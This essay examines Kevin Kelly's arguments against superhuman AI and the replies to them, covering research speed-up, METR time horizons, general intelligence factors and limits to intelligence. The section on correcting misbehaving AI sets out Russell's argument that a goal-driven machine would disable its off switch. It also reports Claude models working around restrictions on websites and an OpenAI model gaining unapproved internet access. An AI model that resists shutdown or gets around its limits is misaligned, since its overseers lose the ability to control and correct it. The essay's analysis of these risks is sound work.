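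Kelly objects that knowledge depends on evidence from the world, which takes time to gather. Nobody could work out how cells age by reading every paper on biology, because the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Collecting it would take days, months or years of experiments on living things. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

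He repeated all this in 2017 in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on The Technium, and added that a simulation can run faster than the thing it represents only by leaving something out. Somebody then has to check against the real thing whether the omission mattered, and that check can't go faster than the real thing does.

Kelly expects AI to speed up discovery significantly, so his argument only rules out instant progress. How much AI could speed up science depends on how much of the work is waiting. Gene Amdahl, a computer engineer, described the same problem for computers in 1967. If a share *s* of a project's time is waiting that no thinker can shorten, and everything else goes *k* times faster, the whole project goes 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*) times faster. A thinker a thousand times faster would speed up a project that is 60% waiting by a factor of less than 1.7, compared with a factor of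 a thousand for a project with no waiting.

*Think Twice* (2013), a long online reply to Kelly, in effect argues that *s* is not fixed. First, better thinkers need less data. People had lenses for well over 2,000 years before anyone saw a cell through a microscope, and the ancient Greeks had what they needed for a hot-air balloon, but nobody is known to have flown in one until 1783. Half the people in one study recognised Napoleon in a picture of just 42 pixels. Second, researchers could make experiments smaller and faster, run more of them at once, and choose them better. A laboratory robot can already test 1,536 compounds at once, and a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one needs a thousand to learn.

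The historical examples benefit from hindsight, since we know which pieces fit together only because someone eventually fitted them. Parallel work also shortens the search more than the wait for results, because a thousand trials that each last a year still take a year when run side by side. The strongest part of the reply is the point about choosing better experiments. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so a thinker who picked the right one first would save many years even if each trial took just as long.

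Later work on protein folding, the problem in the scenario Kelly mocked, partly supported both sides. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 could accurately predict the shapes of most proteins, which biologists had failed to do for decades, but it had learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over roughly half a century.

### A proof and a drug

Mathematics involves almost no waiting. On 18 October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a version that a computer could check line by line was ready the next day. OpenAI reported the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Earlier that month it had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI*, puts the number the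 model attempted at about 4,000, so it failed to make progress on roughly nine in ten. But a lack of thinking had held back the 372, as thinkism predicts.

Medicine is different. Rentosertib is a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with the help of AI. In September 2026 the company announced the first patient in its Phase 3 trial, the last large test before approval, and the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. The AI helped to find the drug, but it can't make patients' lungs respond any sooner. (Some of the delay comes from regulation, which people could change, so not all of the waiting is a fact of nature.)

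Kelly was right about medicine, but he wrote as if all discovery worked like medicine. The field that matters most for an intelligence explosion is AI research. In 2017 Kelly grouped it with research on cancer and ageing, because inventing new kinds of mind takes data and trial and error as well as intelligence. That is true, but AI experiments run on computers, and many take hours or days. Companies can run more of them by buying more chips, and good ideas can reduce the computing each one needs. AI research therefore involves more waiting for experiments than mathematics does, but much less than medicine, so it could speed up considerably.

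### Is AI getting better exponentially?

Kelly wrote *Why I Don’t Worry About a Super AI* in 2014 in response to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. He treats Lanier as someone raising an alarm about AI, which is odd, because Lanier dismisses the fear of an AI takeover as a distraction from real problems in *The Myth Of AI* (2014).

Kelly's first claim was that AI was not improving exponentially. Researchers could show him exponential growth in inputs, such as processors and training data, but not in the resulting intelligence, partly because nobody had a way to measure it. On existing benchmarks, such as speech recognition, error rates were approaching zero. He concluded that society had decades to adapt. In 2017 he added that AIs were not getting twice as smart every three years, or even every ten.

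Kelly had put the question to Kurzweil and printed his answer in the 2017 essay. Kurzweil said that AI advances by levels, each of which takes exponentially more computation and complexity than the last. Because those inputs do grow exponentially, he said, AI reaches new levels at a steady rate, and not many remained before it matched the human neocortex. He was still comfortable with his date of 2029. Kelly took this as a concession that output was rising only step by step. Kurzweil had conceded that, but not the date, since AI can still reach human level through steady progress.

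The inputs are still growing fast. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the computing capacity added for AI doubles every nine months. Since 2014, researchers have also built measures of output, the best known of which is METR's *time horizon*. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has an AI attempt each task several times and fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, not how long it can work alone.

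*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 model could finish tasks that take a person about 110 minutes, and that the length of task the best models could finish had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR published its latest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time has fallen to about 3.6 months. A working week of 40 hours is some 22 times o3's figure, although METR has changed its tasks in between. Even insiders had expected slower progress. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had guessed in January that the record would reach about 24 hours by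 the end of the year, with 40 hours near the top of her range.

Kelly's claim that no measure of AI output doubles at regular intervals is therefore out of date. The horizon has even doubled faster over time, so it might follow the right-hand column of the table above. METR tested a curve of that type on models released up to March 2025 and found that an ordinary exponential fitted much better. The doubling time has since roughly halved, but one change of pace isn't enough to establish a new pattern. *METR Time Horizons*, written early in 2026, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) took up a sizeable share of computing budgets, but there was no sign of a slowdown by November 2026.

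The trend seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a large systematic error could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3. It is less clear what a doubling means, because twice the hours does not mean twice the ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AIs. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a tenfold increase.

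The other main measure is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, above the earlier trend. In September, Epoch had estimated that scores usually rose about 14 points a year. Progress on this scale looks like Kurzweil's steady steps, while on METR's measure it looks exponential, though both cover much the same models. The two results are compatible because the index has no natural zero. A model that scores 174 is not twice as capable as one that scores 87, just as 20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C. The index can rank models and show a change of pace, but it can't show that intelligence has doubled.

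Kelly was right that intelligence lacks a proper unit. But this also undermines his reassurance that there would be decades of warning. If growth can be exponential on one measure and not on another, the lack of exponential growth in 2014 was no reason to expect that warning.

A better reason for patience is that both measures rely heavily on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Newsroom America reports that AIs designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried the two models at the top of the index on Epoch's own work, and neither met the standard expected of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons estimated from the index with data on real work inside the AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal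 figure and 41 times Google's.

A 33-fold gap is large, but if it stays fixed, it means a delay of only five doublings, or about a year and a half at the current pace. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would make the delay longer, perhaps much longer. Nobody has enough data on real work yet to know whether it is.

### Changing an AI that misbehaves

Kelly's second claim in the 2014 essay is that AIs can be corrected. As far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision its creators regretted, and if one did, he wrote, "then we change their algorithms". He found it hard to imagine an AI locking its makers out, partly because he couldn't see what the AI would gain.

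Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answers this in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). He argues that a machine can't achieve its goal if someone switches it off, so a sufficiently intelligent one will take steps to prevent this, even if it has no wish to stay alive. Suppose a machine estimates a 10% chance that its operators will stop it before it finishes a job, and a 2% chance that disabling the off switch will go wrong. Its chance of finishing is 90% if it leaves the switch alone and 98% if it disables it. If its only goal is to finish the job, it will disable the switch. The same applies to reprogramming, because a machine with a new goal will no longer pursue the old one.

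Kelly himself came close to seeing why one might expect AIs to resist correction. He noted that people can't easily rewrite their own minds, suggested that evolution may have had good reason to prevent it, and added that AIs "may need the same self-protection".

Russell's argument applies only to a machine that pursues a fixed goal, understands that people can stop it, and can act to prevent them. His remedy is to stop building machines with fixed goals. Kelly could add that engineers can train a system to stop when told, and test whether it does.

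Two reports from late 2026 are relevant here. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October, describes Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's most advanced training now runs without live internet access.

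The first half of Kelly's claim is plainly no longer true, because a company that stops its most important work over a decision regrets that decision. The second half has held up better, since in both cases people noticed the problem and acted on it. Working around a restriction is much less serious than resisting shutdown, but it follows the logic Russell described, because the restriction stood between the model and its task.

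The correction also differed somewhat from what Kelly expected. A neural network has no faulty line of code to replace, and retraining is a less exact remedy. Both companies immediately limited what their models could reach. This is closer to the advice of Lanier, who thought society should worry less about algorithms and more about *actuators*, the parts of a system that act on the physical world.

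OpenAI could halt the research for eleven days because no hospital or power grid depended on it. Kelly had already conceded to Kaczynski that it may be impossible to stop a system society depends on. That is a serious objection to his 2014 claim, even if no machine ever resists.

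## The Myth of a Superhuman AI (2017) and the replies to it

*The AI Cargo Cult*, subtitled "The Myth of a Superhuman AI", drew Kelly's objections together. It appeared in the online technology magazine Backchannel on 25 April 2017, and he also posted it on The Technium under the subtitle alone. Cargo cults arose on Pacific islands, mainly in Melanesia, though Kelly places them in Micronesia. People there had seen wartime aircraft drop goods and prayed for the planes to return. Kelly suspected that believers in superhuman AI would wait just as long for it.

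Audiences most often asked Kelly whether AIs would outsmart people, take their jobs and resources, and drive them extinct. He also mentions nine experts at a recent conference who all agreed that superhuman AI was inevitable and not far off. He doesn't name the conference, but the description fits a panel at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. Sam Harris' *Superintelligence* (2017) lists the nine panelists, including Bostrom, Kurzweil, Russell and Elon Musk. According to The Next Web's *Stephen Hawking thinks AI will cure disease if it doesn’t kill us* (2017), they all said that superintelligence was possible, which is a weaker claim than the one Kelly describes.

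The essay spread quickly. The Long Now Foundation, which Kelly co-founded, called it "widely-shared", and Boing Boing summarised it with approval. The New Atlantis linked it to the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's attack on the idea that a single number can rank people's minds.

Kelly lists five assumptions behind the fear of an AI takeover and sets a "heresy" against each:

| What believers assume, according to Kelly | Kelly's counter-claim |
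|---|---|
| AI is already overtaking people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing |
| People will build AIs with general intelligence like their own | Human minds are not general, and AIs won't be either |
| Engineers can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit how closely anyone can copy human thinking in another material |
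| Intelligence can grow without limit | No dimension of intelligence is infinite |
| An exploding superintelligence could solve most problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

The last pair is the argument about thinkism again, and the first assumption repeats his earlier claim about exponential growth.

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, points out in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* that superintelligence could exist even if all five of Kelly's counter-claims were true. It would only have to outperform people, which doesn't require it to be human-like or unlimited.

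### Does "smarter than humans" mean anything?

Kelly thinks people picture intelligence as a ladder, with mice near the bottom, geniuses near the top and AI about to pass them. He compares this to the old ladder of evolution. Every living species descends from an unbroken line about three billion years long, so he considers a cockroach as highly evolved as a person. He challenges anyone to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a pocket calculator is exceptionally good at arithmetic.

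Kelly accepts that machines will beat people at many things, but denies that any one machine will beat them at everything. After 200 years of industry, machines as a class outdo the human body, but no single machine can outdo an average person at everything that person does.

The point about evolution proves little, because moles and eagles have evolved for equally long, and eagles see much better. Felten's reply addresses the rest of Kelly's argument. He leaves open whether machine intelligence must have many dimensions, but says "smarter" would still mean something if it did. He gives the example of playing centre field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, judging pitches, and hitting both accurately and hard, but every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at all of these.

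Suppose three minds have the abilities below, each scored out of ten. Stocktaking depends 60% on memory, 30% on calculation and 10% on planning. Negotiation depends 10% on memory, 10% on calculation and 80% on planning.

| Mind | Memory | Calculation | Planning | Stocktaking | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 9 | 6.6 | 8.5 |
| C | 9 | 8 | 3 | 8.1 | 4.1 |

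B *dominates* A, meaning it is at least as good at everything and better at something. B will therefore beat A at both jobs, however they weight the three abilities, so Felten is right about this pair. Kelly is right about A and C, because C is better at stocktaking and A is better at negotiation, and it makes no sense to ask which is smarter until someone names the job.

Kelly could add that domination gets rarer as the number of abilities grows. If a coin toss decided which of two minds was better at each ability, one would dominate the other 25% of the time with three abilities, but only 0.2% of the time with ten. But this assumes the abilities are unrelated.

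Russell argues that domination isn't necessary. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for strings of digits, so by Kelly's standard nobody could call people smarter than chimpanzees. But chimpanzees survive only because people allow it. This is a good answer to the claim that the comparison is meaningless, since one species can be worse at an important ability and still decide what happens to the other. The example doesn't show that a machine will have the abilities that matter most, which for people include language and learning from earlier generations.

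Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, had mocked this kind of argument on 1 April, just over three weeks before Kelly's essay came out. They give a mock proof that no machine can ever be larger than a person, partly because nobody can say whether "larger" refers to height, weight, volume or something else. The joke works because a cargo ship exceeds a person in all three. Kelly could fairly reply that height, weight and volume are usually correlated, while mental abilities might not be, though researchers can test whether they are.

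### One factor, many weak spots

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists measure this tendency with a single factor, the weighted sum of all the test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between people as possible. For human tests it typically accounts for 40% to 60% of that variation. The New Atlantis, which sided with Kelly, conceded in a postscript that people's abilities tend to be correlated.

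Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, did the same for AI. He used the 19 models that had scores on all five of his chosen benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. One factor accounted for 90% of the variation. Part of this is because newer models beat older ones at everything, so Krakauer subtracted the score predicted by each model's release date. The factor still accounted for 77%.

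Krakauer also concludes that gains in one ability come at the expense of another, which would support Kelly. Once he removed the general factor, most of the remaining correlations between abilities were negative. For example, models that were better at arithmetic than their general level would suggest were worse at science.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. When five tests count almost equally towards the general factor, as they did here, each model's leftover scores must add up to about zero, so the leftover correlations will average roughly −0.25 even if there are no trade-offs. Krakauer's average was −0.24. His figures do show that models have different relative strengths. He found that the factor captured 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024 but 77% among those from the following six months. He attributes the drop to specialisation, but each group had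 only seven models.

A common factor shows that abilities tend to rise together, but their levels relative to people's may still differ widely. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also found a general factor across ten benchmarks and 156 models. They then gave ten leading models three tests from neuropsychology. In one, the player opens boxes in search of hidden tokens and must work out which boxes are still worth opening. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 0.63 out of 1 with pictures alone and 0.99 with the same information added as text. The 11 people who took the test did about equally well either way. On text alone, the best models matched or beat people on all three tests.

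AI agents show similar gaps in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", describes how unevenly the company's agents perform in AI research. They completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a trained model.

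For now, AI looks more like C in the table than like B, much as Kelly expected. But its profile of abilities is changing. If most abilities keep improving together, machines will pass people at one thing after another, as Felten predicted, and will dominate once they pass people at the ability that improves slowest. They could have enormous influence well before then, as Russell's chimpanzee example shows.

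### No free lunch

If Kelly's second argument is right, AI might stay uneven permanently. He says human intelligence isn't general, because it evolved to keep one species alive on one planet, and that it occupies only a corner of the space of possible minds. He also argues that engineers can't optimise everything at once, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. In a later interview, *Episode 75* of Voices in AI, he compared building a general intelligence to trying to build a "general purpose organism".

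The neuroscientist Erik Hoel supported Kelly in a July 2017 essay, now on The Intrinsic Perspective, using David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorem. According to the theorem, no problem-solving method beats any other on average across all possible problems.

For example, suppose a program is given the results of two coin flips and has to predict the third. There are eight possible sequences of heads (H) and tails (T). A program that always predicts a repeat of the second flip will be right for HHH, THH, HTT and TTT, and one that always predicts a change will be right for the other four. Any other rule also gets four out of eight.

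The theorem treats all sequences as equally likely, but the real world is full of patterns, so a learner can become more general with little loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in 2017 on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in reply to the AI researcher François Chollet, who had used the theorem against the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's example is Laplace's rule, which puts the chance of another head at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is about two-thirds. The rule can estimate any coin's bias, and it loses very little if the coin is fair. A person, who is more general still, would notice that HTTHTTHTT repeats, while the rule would only estimate that heads come up a third of the time.

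Hoel accepts that the theorem has limits, so he relies on a looser "No Free Lunch principle" that getting better at one thing means getting worse at another. No animal could be hardier than a tardigrade (a microscopic animal that survives almost anything), multiply faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Likewise, he argues, no single mind could play perfect Go, bluff at poker, factor huge numbers and plan world domination.

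A reader points out the weakness in a comment below the essay, which is that a mind has to give up one ability for another only if it is already at the limit of what is possible. Suppose no mind in the table above can have abilities that add up to more than 22. B is at that limit and can't improve at anything without getting worse at something else, but it still dominates A, whose abilities add up to 15.

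*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a 2017 reply to Kelly and Hoel by a blogger called Kaura, gives reasons to think that people are more like A. A brain has to run on little energy, get rid of its heat and fit through a birth canal that can't be much wider in an animal that walks upright. Its nerve cells are already nearly as small as they can be without misfiring at random. Social life was also a constraint, because evolution favoured people who got on with their group, and a likeable person could rely on cleverer friends. People also have to combine their knowledge through language, which is slow and vague.

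A machine need not have any of these constraints, but it has others, such as the need for chips, electricity and cooling. Kaura also grants that brains still had strong advantages over supercomputers at some tasks. The reply argues convincingly that evolution left room for improvement, but it doesn't establish how much.

Hoel also expected specialists to outcompete any generalist. That was a fair description of AI in 2017, when separate systems filtered spam and flew planes. In a note he added later, he says that single systems now do very well at several tasks and that he expects human-level general AI in his lifetime, though he still thinks superintelligence is impossible. A proper test would compare a general model with a specialised one that cost as much to build. The factor studies don't make this comparison, so they are only indirect evidence.

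Even if specialists remain better at their own tasks, a generalist can use them. Calculators have been better than accountants at arithmetic for decades, and accountants use them as tools. Kelly hopes that people will work alongside hundreds of different specialised AIs. Someone or something has to be general enough to combine their output, and he takes for granted that it will be a person.

### Silicon and living tissue

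Kelly's third argument starts from the Church-Turing thesis, which he dates to 1950 and takes to mean that all computation above a certain threshold is equivalent, given infinite memory and time. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed it in 1936. The thesis is that a Turing machine, a very simple imaginary computer, can carry out any calculation a person could do by following fixed rules. Turing also proved that one such machine can imitate all the others, which is closer to what Kelly has in mind. The machine must have unlimited memory, but any calculation that finishes uses a finite amount of memory and time. None of this shows that a brain is a computer, or how fast an imitation of a brain would run.

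Kelly is right that speed matters in practice. He concludes that only similar materials can produce similar thinking in real time, so a truly human-like mind would need human-like tissue, and the cheapest way to make that is to have a baby. This doesn't follow, because a machine that performs each step 1,000 times faster will finish ten times sooner even if imitating the process takes 100 times as many steps. Whether engineers could do this for a brain depends on the numbers, which Kelly doesn't give. Kaura accepts that copying a brain in every detail would be inefficient, but sees no need to copy all its noise.

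A machine need not think like a person to be dangerous. Kelly points out that inventors failed to fly when they copied flapping wings, and succeeded when they attached propellers to a fixed wing, which no animal has. He uses this example to argue that AI will be different from human thought, not above it. But aeroplanes also fly faster than any bird and carry far more. Similarly, a machine that was better than people at predicting and influencing events could do great harm even if its thinking was completely alien. Kelly considers this alienness AI's chief asset, but it would also make the machine harder to predict.

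### How far away is the limit?

Kelly's fourth argument is that intelligence is probably finite because temperature, speed and other physical quantities are. He includes space among these, though physicists don't know whether space is finite. He then asks how anyone can be sure that humans aren't already at the maximum.

Russell lists the argument from finite quantities among those that "hardly merit refutation". The reader who replied to Hoel shows why with a comparison to speed. Nothing can travel faster than light, but light is about 24 million times faster than the fastest sprinter, which leaves plenty of room for cars and rockets. Similarly, intelligence could have a finite limit that still leaves room for superintelligence above the human level.

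Kelly offers no evidence that the limit is close, and only says that nobody has shown otherwise. Some evidence came later that year, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned Go in three days by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. People had studied the game for well over 2,000 years, so in that dimension at least they were not near the limit.

Go is a narrow skill, and Kelly always accepted that machines would beat humans at narrow skills. But his essay lists 26 kinds of mind that might be superior to ours in some way, and several undermine his case. One is a general problem-solver without self-awareness, although his second argument rules out general minds. Another is a mind that can surpass itself, which an intelligence explosion requires.

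The first mind on Kelly's list, which he considers the easiest to imagine, is like a human mind but answers faster. At 1,000 times human speed, it would do a year's thinking in under nine hours, and would far outpace people at work that involves little waiting for experiments.

### Two asteroids

Kelly ends by admitting that he could be wrong. He thinks an AI singularity is highly unlikely but puts its chance at "greater than zero", and he supports efforts to build friendly AI, meaning AI whose values match people's. These are large concessions from someone who has just called superhuman AI a myth, and his arguments show at most that it is unlikely.

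They also bring him close to his opponents. Garfinkel and colleagues note in a footnote that many academics who worry about such machines accept that the machines are unlikely to arrive soon, but want to prepare anyway, for the same reason that people wear seatbelts. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, a 2020 review of Russell's book on AI, quotes a joke from the book that sceptics and believers want the same thing. Both want a couple of bright people to start on the problem, without panic or a ban on research.

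The remaining disagreement is about how much the risk should influence other decisions. Kelly compares it to the risk of an asteroid strike, which is possible and would be catastrophic. He thinks people should support the B612 Foundation, which works to protect the Earth from asteroids, but should not let that risk determine climate policy, space travel or city planning.

Russell argues that a distant danger may need early work because nobody knows how long a solution will take. If astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, he writes, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on it. He was answering another sceptic, the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had compared fear of superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The argument is a good answer to Ng but not to Kelly, because the asteroid is already on its way and Kelly thinks superintelligence may never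 come.

Neither comparison shows how likely the danger is. "Greater than zero" could mean one in a billion or one in ten. Kelly's advice is sensible at one in a billion, but at one in ten even city planners would have to take the danger into account. Astronomers can estimate the odds of an impact from past craters and the asteroids they track, but there is no similar record for superintelligence. Unlike asteroids, more capable AI is something companies are spending heavily to build, so the odds also depend partly on what people decide to do.
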